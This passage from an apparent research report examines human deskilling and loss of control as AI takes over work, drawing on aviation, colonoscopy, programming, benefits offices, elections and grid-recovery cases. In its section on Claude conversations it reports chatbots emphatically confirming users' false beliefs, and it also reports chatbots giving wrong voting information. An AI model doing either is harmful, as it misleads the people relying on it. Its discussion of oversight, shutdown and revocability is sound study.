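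The 16 pilots mostly flew well by hand, though only two said they even sometimes practised with all the automatic aids off. During arrival, their accuracy in keeping to course, speed and altitude did not differ significantly between flying by hand and using the autopilot. They also made few errors by hand on the approach, but had more trouble with speed when they had to break off a landing and climb away.

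The pilots did much worse at the thinking that manual flight requires. When they had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the computer, 15 of the 16 tuned the equipment correctly, so they had not forgotten how to use it. But they lost track of where they were and what came next. Seven were off by at least two nautical miles in judging the point at which a pilot must abandon a landing, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

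Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the system that warns of faulty instruments. When the altimeter began to lag, every pilot noticed a problem, but five never checked the other altimeters, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. In another test, all the airspeed readings were false, and 15 pilots let the plane slow until the stall warning went off. Pilots whose airline training had included practice with puzzling readings did no better, possibly because such training covers only a few familiar faults.

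Nobody had tested these pilots earlier in their careers, so their loss of skill is an inference. False airspeed readings would also challenge a well-practiced pilot. But the pattern matches a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues cite, in which pilots trained, went four months without flying and were then tested again. Their hand-eye skills lasted, but their memory for procedures had faded considerably.

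Hand-flying skill may also fade more than the study of 16 pilots suggests. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly chosen airline pilots on a manual landing approach and found that precision differed significantly between groups with different amounts of practice and training. The paper attributes the differences to automation, but long-haul crews also make only a few flights a month, so the two causes are hard to separate.

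These results suggest that an engineer in the city who has spent ten years watching software might still be able to turn a valve but struggle to work out which one to turn.

### Doctors after AI arrives

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and removes them. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

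*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspicious growths on the screen. The AI was on for some days and off for others, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the 648 examinations done without AI in the three months after. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

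*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The study counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so its rates can't be compared directly with the Polish ones.

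| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced Norwegian doctors did better with AI. Their rate also looked higher after the AI period than before it, but the difference disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor did each examination. The three doctors with the lowest rates at the start did very few examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average. With so few examinations, the study could also have missed a modest change. The figures for the experienced doctors are more certain, and they make a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate unlikely.

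A longer study had similar results. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes research by Okumura and colleagues, who studied more than 4,700 colonoscopies at one centre over three years and found that doctors' performance without AI did not decline. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. However, the team included developers of the AI system, and doctors may improve over three years for other reasons.

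Pedersen and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the conflicting results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. The Polish doctors may have searched less carefully because they were used to its help, and might have recovered after a while without it. If so, people would perform worst just after a sudden AI outage. Neither study measured how quickly doctors recover.

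### Whether busier clinics explain the Polish result

Other things besides the AI changed between the two periods that the Polish study compared. Poland suspended its national bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Doctors might have hurried, or the new patients might have had fewer adenomas.

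The increase is a poor measure of workload, though, because the doctors had also stopped doing screening examinations, which the study did not count. Their total work may have grown much less, or not at all. The time each doctor spent looking would be the best check, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on it. They adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower after the AI arrived.

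Detection with AI was 25.3%, also below the old rate. Both rates could have been lower because of a general cause, such as hurried doctors or healthier patients, or because doctors became less vigilant and the AI only partly made up for it. Chance may also have exaggerated the fall. The clinic with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, had the largest drop, and unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

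*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which collects the published criticisms, adds that the doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, and argues that this is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because advanced adenomas are rare, at about six per 100 examinations, and the study was too small to rule out a fall of nearly half in how often the doctors found them.

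The Polish result is therefore a reasonable warning but an unreliable estimate of how much skill doctors lose by using AI. A better trial would randomly choose which doctors get AI, then test all of them without it.

### Programmers who never learn

Researchers have run such randomised trials on learning, where an hour is long enough to see an effect. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study done through the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who knew the language Python but were new to Trio, a Python toolkit. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

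The programmers with AI scored 50% on average and those without it scored 67%, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*. The programmers with AI finished slightly faster, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding faults in code. A typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, while a typical programmer with AI ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think that people learned by fixing those errors. If they are right, AI most weakens the skill that people need to check its work.

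How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

| Use of the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check and fix their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
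| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The groups are tiny, and the programmers chose these methods themselves, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious to begin with. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it can't show whether the others would have caught up after a few months in a job. On the other hand, the assistant only answered questions in a chat window, while today's coding agents can do the whole task, which leaves a beginner fewer errors to learn from.

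Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran larger trials, with 1,222 people in total. In one, people solved fraction problems with or without an AI assistant, and those who had it lost it without warning before the last three problems. On those three, people who had used AI got 57% right, compared with 74% for the others. But the researchers had excluded anyone who did badly in the earlier part, and people with weak arithmetic could avoid exclusion by copying the AI's answers. A second trial fixed this by testing everyone beforehand. This time the AI group got 71% right and the others 77%, and the smaller gap suggests that much of the first result came from the flaw.

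In the second trial, people who said they had mainly asked for answers got 65% right at the end, while those who had asked for hints got 76%, about the same as people without AI. All the groups had started at a similar level.

Fifteen minutes is too short for adults to forget fractions, so the participants had probably missed some useful practice or become less willing to make an effort, especially since they earned nothing extra for correct answers. People trying to restore a water supply would have more reason to persist.

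Results from other short experiments differ. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) randomly assigned some people to use AI on a problem-solving task, then questioned everyone about the task without AI. Those who had used AI did no worse than those who hadn't, and among less educated people, AI users did slightly better. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, while those who had not asked solved 3.86. Weaker puzzle-solvers may have been more likely to ask, so this doesn't show that the help made them worse. The study also found that people did less well alone than their results with AI suggested, so a manager who judges staff by their work with AI could overestimate how well they would cope in an outage.

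### AI that teaches

Some kinds of AI help people learn. *AI Cosmos* (2026) compared an AI system designed for teaching with an ordinary assistant. People learned more from the teaching system, by about half a standard deviation, which would move an average learner to roughly the 71st percentile of the other group. The groups were small, so the true effect could be anywhere from slight to very large. Liu and colleagues cite a trial in which AI help during mathematics practice harmed school students' later results, while a version designed as a tutor did less harm.

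This is a good answer to the claim that AI necessarily destroys skill, but workplaces may not use AI this way. In the second fractions trial, 61% of those given AI said they had mainly asked for answers. An employer who wants a repair finished by noon has little reason to prefer an assistant that makes an engineer think for longer. A water company could still use a teaching system to train a new valve crew, if someone later checked whether the crew could work without it.

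### Accountants who lost their software

Outside the laboratory, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, studied an IT services firm whose managers dropped a program that kept accounts of fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. The program was conventional software, not AI, and had appeared to work well. The accountants had used it for more than a decade and, Scientific American reports, had forgotten how to do several routine tasks without it. The change disrupted the firm's work and, according to UQ SchoolsNet's *AI and skillsets* (2024), its clients' business.

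The loss had stayed hidden until then. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, a later paper by Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), describes how growing reliance on automation made both staff and the organisation complacent. People paid less attention to what the program was doing, did less to maintain their knowledge and checked the results less carefully. Each habit makes the others harder to correct, since someone who no longer understands a calculation can't easily spot a mistake in it. Workers and managers may not realise that the skill has gone.

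One firm can't show how common this is, and nobody had tested the accountants before they began using the program. But the case shows that a whole department can lose a skill even when its staff stay.

### Whether the skill is worth keeping

People have given up many skills without regret, and keeping one costs money. Suppose a crew that can work the valves costs $1 million a year, and the software fails badly once every 20 years. The crew pays for itself only if it prevents more than $20 million of damage in each failure. That is plausible for a city's water supply, but not for most office work. In *Technology-induced erosion of skills*, Penttinen accepts that organisations have to drop obsolete skills to benefit from automation, but thinks the loss becomes a problem when workers remain accountable for tasks they no longer understand.

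People need skill even when the AI is reliable, because they have to catch its mistakes while it is running as well as take over when it stops. An engineer who doesn't understand the pipe network can't tell when the AI's instruction to open a valve is wrong. People are also least prepared for rare failures, as Bainbridge argued, so more reliable software can make each remaining failure more harmful even while it reduces the total harm.

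Another AI could replace a failed one, and for many tasks this would be cheaper and better than keeping people in practice. But it would have to be ready to run the city's pumps, and it might have the same fault as the first. Even if the second system worked, somebody would have to decide that the first could no longer be trusted, which takes some understanding of the job. A city might reasonably give up most manual skills if it kept a few people who could make that decision and run a basic service by hand.

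### From one person to a grid or hospital

Organisations have protections that the people in these experiments lacked, including written procedures, colleagues and specialists on call. In the simulator, five of 16 pilots failed to check the other altimeters. If two pilots shared a cockpit and their lapses were unrelated, both would fail to check only about 10% of the time. A real copilot would also speak up, which the one in the experiment was told not to do.

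But colleagues who have relied on the same system for the same length of time have probably forgotten the same things. The chance that both would miss the fault could then be much closer to 31%, the rate for one pilot. Everyone at the accounting firm had used the same program, so asking a colleague may not have helped much.

None of these experiments tested the effect of losing staff, which could matter more than any fall in individual skill. Suppose a city has ten pumping stations, and running one by hand around the clock takes three people. If the city keeps only six engineers, they could run only two stations, even if every one of them did well on a test of skill. Hospitals and power grids have the same problem when manual work needs many more people than supervising the AI does.

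Replacing lost staff also takes time. Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees needed several hundred colonoscopies to reach an adequate detection rate. Trainees also need experienced doctors to teach them. A hospital could borrow specialists from other hospitals, unless those hospitals had also cut their staff.

Better data could show whether this is happening. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that experiments can measure learning only on a small scale, while records of AI use cover huge numbers of people but don't show what they learn. An employer can get data that neither source provides by having its own staff work without AI from time to time.

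## Studies of decision-making: whether people still steer when AI informs and acts

An engineer who can still work the valves can't help much if nobody tells her the software has gone wrong, or if nobody can order a change. The warning and the order both depend on a decision channel, the steps by which people learn what is happening, decide what to do and have the decision put into effect. If AI systems carry out most of these steps, people might still sign every order but have little effect on the result.

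Studies of decision-making are relevant to the second step of the chain, especially to services that keep running but are no longer accountable to people. Most observe one person making one decision at a time, so they can't show whether a society could still change course.

### Four stages of a decision

A decision channel has four stages: information, advice, choice and execution. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed a similar division in 2000 and pointed out that designers can automate each stage to a different degree. For example, a city's benefits office could use AI to prepare decisions on housing support and have an official approve each one.

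| Stage | What the AI does | How the official can lose control and still sign |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Summarises the claimant's file | The summary leaves out a doctor's letter, so she never learns that the claimant is too ill to work |
| Advice | Recommends paying or refusing | It recommends refusal and doesn't mention an exception for hardship |
| Choice | Fills in the decision for her to confirm | Confirming takes one click, but changing the decision takes a written justification and puts her behind her daily target |
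| Execution | Sends the payment or the refusal letter | She orders a payment, but the payment software blocks it |

Losses at the information stage are the hardest to notice because everything afterwards looks normal. In August 2003, the power grid looked normal to operators in Ohio because their alarms had failed without alerting them. A blocked payment is easier to notice because the claimant will probably call to ask about it.

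If the official has to approve 400 decisions in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. Reading a file properly might take ten minutes, so she could read 48, or 12%. If the AI is wrong in 3% of cases, the day's work contains 12 mistakes. If she read 48 files at random and approved the rest unread, she would find one or two of the 12. She could skim all 400 instead, but would catch only mistakes that show up in the summary.

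The random sample is still useful for estimating how often the AI is wrong. After 20 working days she would have read 960 files and found about 29 mistakes, which suggests an error rate of roughly 2% to 4%. Her managers could then have the system corrected or withdrawn. The office can therefore keep control of the system after the official has lost control of individual cases, as long as somebody takes the sample and acts on it.

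### Whether people catch wrong advice

Experimenters can measure how well people check AI by giving them deliberately wrong advice. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious breast scans looked, and showed them ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of scans correctly when the supposed AI rating was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% correctly when it was right and 46% when it was wrong.

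Sarah Jabbour and colleagues ran a larger experiment the same year, with 457 hospital clinicians who diagnosed patients from written cases. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. An accurate AI model raised their accuracy by about 3 percentage points, and a systematically biased one lowered it by about 11. Some clinicians also saw an explanation of what the model had based its answer on. With the biased model, the explanation recovered only about 2 of the 11 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

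Training people to use AI may not solve the problem. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI worked through six cases using a chatbot's recommendations. The doctors shown errors planted in three of the cases scored 73%, compared with 85% for those shown no planted errors.

These findings don't prove that people overtrust machines more than they overtrust other people. In three Dutch experiments, the last with 1,345 civil servants, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that people were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than the same prediction from a human expert. Senior officials have always signed papers that their juniors prepared, but juniors can object to an instruction or warn a journalist, and one junior's mistake doesn't usually appear in every file at once.

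Two public agencies show how much working conditions affect whether staff overrule a program. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program, simpler than today's AI, to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Staff could change the result but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish campaign group. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who decide which reports of child neglect to investigate used a program that scores each report for risk, and a technical fault gave some reports the wrong score. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule them. Staff could check the scores against what they had learned from the call and from case records.

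An override rate doesn't show how well people catch the AI's mistakes unless we also know how many it made. At the Polish rate, the official in the benefits office would change about two decisions a day. That would be excellent if the AI made only two mistakes, but if it made 12, at least ten got through. The office could estimate the share of mistakes the official catches by planting a few known errors among the files, as airports test their screeners by adding fake images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags.

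People check an AI's suggestion better when they have to think before seeing it. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this with 199 people, using methods such as asking for a decision before showing the suggestion or making people wait for it. People who had to think first followed wrong suggestions less often than people who got the suggestion with an explanation. But they liked the system less, and the methods mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. An official with 72 seconds per file would also not have time for these methods.

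Human checking can make decisions worse. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. If the AI in the benefits office is right 97% of the time and the official alone would be right 90%, many of her corrections will be mistakes.

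This is a good reason to stop asking people to approve every case, but it doesn't justify leaving them out altogether. The 97% measures how well the AI applies the current rules, not whether people still control it. If voters decide that the rules are too harsh, somebody still has to be able to change what the system does.

### Conversations with Claude

People also turn to AI for information and advice in their private lives, usually without a supervisor or auditor. *Who's in Charge?* looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

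One AI model first screened out conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest for three patterns, using a scale of none, mild, moderate or severe. In "reality distortion", the conversation could lead the user to believe something false. In "value judgment distortion", the user lets the AI decide what is right or wrong. In "action distortion", the user hands over decisions or actions that ought to reflect their own values. These patterns correspond roughly to the stages of information, advice and choice. The researchers describe what they rated as "potential" because a conversation can carry the risk without doing any harm.

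| Pattern | Example of a severe case | Severe potential | Signs that it had actually happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgment distortion | The user trusts only the AI's moral guidance | 0.01% to 0.1% | None found |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.018% |

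Severe reality distortion appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 76,000 such cases daily. Usually the user suggested the false belief and the AI emphatically agreed. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software development.

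In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated conversations, users approved of those with moderate or severe potential more often than average, for all three patterns. Ratings were below average when users showed signs of having acted on the AI's words against their own values, often with regret. But ratings stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false. A company that judged its AI by customer satisfaction would miss this harm, or might even encourage it.

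The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell why. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

A conversation log doesn't show what the user really values or what they did afterwards. Someone who sends a message that Claude wrote and regrets it a week later may never mention it. The researchers therefore think their figures for actual harm are probably too low. The ratings are also rough. The model's rating was within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases, but the scale has only four levels, so "moderate" and "severe" count as agreement.

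In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had people write about social media with an AI assistant that favoured one side. Both their texts and the views they reported afterwards moved towards the assistant's opinion. *Who's in Charge?* describes how this might affect public decisions. In its example, a resident who values a local forest but is short of time asks an AI to write a comment on a plan to clear it, and the comment doesn't reflect what the resident thinks. If hundreds of residents did the same, the council would still not know what they wanted after reading every comment.

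### Voters who ask chatbots

Elections are the main way most people tell a government what to do. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a September 2026 poll of 2,140 US adults by AP-NORC, a research centre. Ahead of the November midterm elections, 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, 12% to find out how to vote, and 10% to decide whom to vote for.

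The National Conference on Citizenship found that a much larger share of Americans, two in five, had used AI to look up election information (cited in Schaul and Duncan 2026, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*). AP-NORC asked about particular uses in a single election, which may explain the difference. Both figures are likely to grow, since about half of US adults used chatbots in a June 2026 Pew survey, up from a third in 2024 (cited in States United's *AI and Elections*).

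Several groups tested the chatbots' answers in 2026. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a study for Gardner's nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, that took its questions from popular Google searches. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested general questions about voting. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a test by the company Forum AI. Schaul and Duncan had six chatbots write voter guides for addresses in every US county.

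| Test | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gardner, October | Outdated or inaccurate answer about how to vote | 13.9% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, September | Incomplete, inaccurate or outdated answer in English | 29% |
| Bloomberg Government, May | At least one factual error in an answer about elections | Nearly 36% |
| Schaul and Duncan, October | Voter guide didn't state the congressional district | 48% |

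The percentages differ largely because the tests counted different things. An answer that leaves out the district is unhelpful, but a wrong deadline can keep someone from voting. Gardner found that 5.9% of answers could mislead a voter in this way, while de la Fuente and colleagues found 12%.

Accuracy also varied widely by chatbot. In Gardner's study, a third of Claude's answers about voting were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. According to McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got similar results on the ordinary website.

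If the 12% of adults who turn to AI about how to vote each asked one question, and 5.9% of the answers could mislead them, about 0.7% of adults would get an answer that could mislead them. Many of them would notice the error or see the right date on an official letter. Some elections are decided by less than 0.7% of the vote, but there is no reason to expect all the misled voters to support the same side. A fair comparison would also need error rates for search engines, friends and campaign leaflets, which these tests didn't measure.

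Schaul and Duncan found that the chatbots often cited inaccurate websites that also seemed to have been written with AI. A voter who checked an answer by following the link or asking a second chatbot could find the same mistake and take it for confirmation.

### Programmers who steer AI

AI companies provide early evidence of whether people keep steering when AI does most of the work. At Google DeepMind, AI writes most of the production code, but the company reported in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded that AI was automating some parts of AI research while "humans remain involved", and found no significant acceleration of the work as a whole.

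It is reassuring that people took part in all but about one in eight changes, but the figure is less informative about control, because a person can "steer" by typing a one-line request and accepting whatever comes back, or by rejecting three designs and rewriting the fourth. By the same measure, the official in the benefits office takes part in 100% of decisions. It would be more useful to know how often programmers rejected or substantially altered the AI's work, and how many planted faults reviewers found.

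The figure may also soon be out of date. In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). This doesn't strictly contradict the October report, because AI can contribute a lot while people still take part in most changes. But competition to release models faster gives a company a reason to spend less time on each review.

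### How AI can strengthen people's control

AI can also help people to steer. Before a school board election, David Rand, who studies political persuasion at Cornell University, gave a chatbot an hour-long video of a campaign forum and asked which candidates best matched his values. Friends who followed local politics more closely than he did agreed with his choices, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. Few voters would watch an hour-long school board forum, so many people's realistic alternative is to vote with less information or not at all. Rand warned that AI tends to mirror its users' biases, and he knows far more about these systems than most voters.

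The benefits are also uneven. In Gardner's study, 32% of Spanish-language questions about voting got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Chatbots may therefore be least likely to explain the rules to the people who could gain most from an explanation. Tech Policy Press suggests letting independent auditors examine the quality of chatbots' voting advice and the companies' policies on giving it, which would preserve the benefits better than a ban.

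AI can also make officials easier to check. In 2016, Brazilian volunteers built a program called Rosie that searched congress members' expense claims for suspicious ones and publicised what it found. Citizens were already entitled to inspect these records, but there were too many to read. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argued in 2018 that automated decisions can even be easier to examine than human ones. An auditor could rerun 10,000 old benefit claims through the city's system, changing only the claimant's age, to see which results change, but couldn't test a retired official's decisions this way. The city would have to give the auditor access, which a supplier's contract might forbid.

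People also routinely hand decisions to doctors, accountants and ministers, often without understanding the details. They keep control because they can dismiss the people they rely on, so *Who's in Charge?* doesn't treat deference in itself as disempowerment. A city official who approves AI decisions almost unread has lost control of those cases, but the loss isn't permanent if the city can take the work back.

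### When people can take a decision back

To tell whether delegation is revocable, a city could look for evidence of each of the four parts of effective control:

- **See:** The city has a source of information that doesn't pass through the AI, such as officials who read a random sample of original files, and they find most of the errors that someone has planted.
- **Change:** When the council alters a rule, payments change as intended within a known time.
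- **Stop:** A named person can suspend the system without the supplier's consent, and doing so doesn't damage that person's career.
- **Live with having stopped it:** Enough staff who still have the skill can pay the most urgent claims until a replacement is ready.

If delegation fails any of these conditions, people may have the formal right to revoke it but can't do so in practice. Staff at the Polish job centres had little influence on individual decisions, since they hardly ever changed the program's result. But Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme in 2018, and the government ended it the following year. The country could take these decisions back because the job centres still had staff who could decide what help to offer.

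Campaigners had obtained documents about the program, and the judges could read the law themselves, so the tribunal did not have to rely on the program for information about how well it was working. Revoking a delegation is itself a decision, with stages of information, advice, choice and execution. If the council learned about errors in the benefits system only from reports written by the same AI, it could keep every legal power to withdraw the system and never find a reason to use it.

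## Scenario studies and drills: whether control could be recovered

Every blackout and outage in the case reports ended. A permanent loss of control also needs the fourth step of the chain, in which nobody ever repairs the loss. No society has gone through this with AI, so researchers rely on scenario studies, in which they assume a disaster and calculate what would follow, and on drills, in which people practise recovering from one. A scenario study can't show that its assumptions will come true, and a drill covers only the failures its planners thought of.

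### What a permanent loss requires

Suppose the city's pump software fails after the manual crew has gone. Water could come back if engineers got the software working again, another supplier installed a different system, or the city trained a new crew and repaired the valves. The interruption would be long if all three failed for a while, and permanent only if all three stayed impossible, both in the city and everywhere that could send help.

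Sienicki and Sienicki want separate evidence for each part of such a story: how the trouble starts, how it spreads, why nobody stops it, and why nobody can restore what was lost. Strong evidence for one part does not support the next. Blackout reports, for instance, are good evidence of how failures spread but very weak evidence of whether people could rebuild over 50 years.

Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish how much influence people have today from how likely they are to lose it for good. After a flood, residents under emergency rule may have almost no say for a month and still be very likely to get it back. Residents of a city that is retiring its last engineers and auditors may have more say today but be more likely to lose it permanently.

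A society can keep its people, knowledge and equipment and still fail to recover because it can't bring them together. A city's retired engineers may live a few streets apart, with the valve keys in a depot and spare pumps in the next town, but if the phones are dead and nobody knows who is in charge, the pumps stay where they are. This could greatly prolong an interruption, but it is a weaker reason to expect a permanent one, since people can eventually walk to meet each other and organise.

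Loss of control would be permanent only if something kept blocking every route to recovery. The knowledge might be gone everywhere, or people might be unable to make the tools without the system that failed. Both obstacles tend to weaken with time, because people ran waterworks before computers existed and could learn to do it again if enough of them survived. Somebody powerful might also prevent the repair or be unwilling to pay for it, and that obstacle can last as long as they stay in power. Permanent loss of control is therefore easier to imagine where services keep running for someone else's benefit than where they stop.

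Past recoveries are also an uncertain guide to future ones. Suppose a country has a 9% chance of a catastrophe involving AI that it would recover from, and a 1% chance of one that it would not. If a catastrophe happens, its chance of recovery is 90%. Better safeguards then reduce the first risk to 1% and the second to 0.5%. The chance of recovery after a catastrophe drops to about 67%, although the risk of a permanent loss has halved. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore warn against judging a safeguard by the recovery rate alone.

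### A switch that nobody can afford to use

A common reply to worries about AI is that people can always turn it off. Sienicki and Sienicki agree that this is often a practical safeguard. It works if people recognise the danger in time, can reach all the parts involved, and can stop them without creating a greater hazard. An owner with the right and the means to switch a system off may still be unable to meet the last condition, like the mayor with ambulance dispatch.

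Suppose the mayor learns that a fault in the dispatch software causes one death a month. Training human dispatchers would take six months, and 20 people would die if the city had no dispatch during that time.

| Choice | Extra deaths over two years |
|---|---|
| Leave the software on | 24 |
| Switch it off now, then train dispatchers | 20 |
| Train dispatchers first, then switch it off | 6 |

A mayor who considers only the coming month will never switch the faulty software off, because leaving it on leads to one death and switching it off leads to more than three. Over two years, though, leaving it on is the worst choice, and the best is to build the replacement while the software is still running. A city that can't stop using it today may therefore be able to stop later. But this works only if somebody pays for the training in advance and the fault causes deaths slowly enough. If it caused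 ten deaths a month, 60 people would die during the six months of waiting, and the mayor would do better to switch the software off at once.

Shutting down one system may also leave its effects in place. If the dispatch software had already sent a faulty rota to every ambulance station, the stations would keep following it until someone told them to stop.

### When a threat weakens the response to it

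The essay *Disempowerment spirals* suggests a reason why people don't stop disasters once they get bad enough. In a disempowerment spiral, a threat reduces people's capacity to respond to it, which lets the threat grow and reduce that capacity further. When organised crime takes over a city, it intimidates witnesses and bribes police officers, and each success makes the next one easier. Similarly, HIV attacks the immune system that would otherwise fight it.

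The essay divides the capacity to respond into reasoning (noticing a problem and working out what to do), implementation (doing it), and coordination (getting people to act together). AI could weaken all three without attacking anyone. Engineers who rely on software to find faults may lose the ability to find them without it, their city may sell the tools for manual work, and residents who get conflicting advice from chatbots may not agree on what has gone wrong.

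At some point, which the essay calls the critical threshold, the people affected can no longer recover without outside help. A simple calculation shows why this can happen while they still seem to be coping. Suppose ten new faults appear in the city's water network every week. The repair crew can fix 16 a week when everything else works, but each ten unrepaired faults make its own work harder and cost it one repair a week. With a backlog of B faults,

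repairs per week = 16 − B/10

The crew keeps up as long as it fixes at least ten faults a week, so the threshold is a backlog of 60. With a backlog of 50, it fixes 11 a week and slowly catches up. With a backlog of 70, it fixes nine a week and falls further behind, although it is still working at more than half its normal rate. If a neighbouring city sends enough people to fix three more faults a week, the threshold rises to 90 and the crew can catch up from 70.

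The essay concludes that people should pay more attention to the early stages of a crisis, when action takes little effort, than to its final stage. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for the general claim is thin. The essay acknowledges having no "tight argument" that most existential risks involve such spirals, and its examples are mostly cases that went badly. The threshold is also hard to identify except in hindsight, when one can judge whether a city crossed it by whether the city recovered. The idea becomes testable only when someone measures quantities such as the backlog and the repair rate beforehand.

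### Restoring power by hand in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, attackers broke into three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. They also tried to destroy the companies' capacity to respond and failed, which makes the case a useful test of whether control can be recovered. According to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, the attacks on the three companies began within 30 minutes of each other. The US government later attributed them to the Russian state.

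The attackers had stolen passwords months earlier and used the companies' own control software to open circuit breakers at dozens of substations. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) describes operators watching the cursors move across their screens, unable to log back in. The attackers then tried to disrupt the recovery.

| Capacity | What the attackers did | What still worked |
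|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Cut the backup power to a control centre, so its operators could not see the grid | Crews could inspect substations in person |
| Implementation | Locked operators out, wiped computers and disabled the devices that carried commands to substations | Crews could close the breakers by hand |
| Coordination | Struck three companies almost at once and flooded one company's phone lines with calls | Each company had its own crews |

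Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers, and most places had power again in less than six hours. Restoring the control systems took much longer. CISA reported two months later that all three companies were still working under constraints, and Sobczak and Behr found that the worst-hit companies spent months in "manual mode" because they could not trust their networks.

The failures stopped compounding because the manual fallback did not depend on anything the attackers could reach. A substation that could be operated only from the control centre would have stayed without power until engineers replaced the disabled devices. The attack was also a harsher test than dependence alone, because the attackers flooded the city's phone lines with calls, which would not happen in an ordinary fault such as a broken pump controller.

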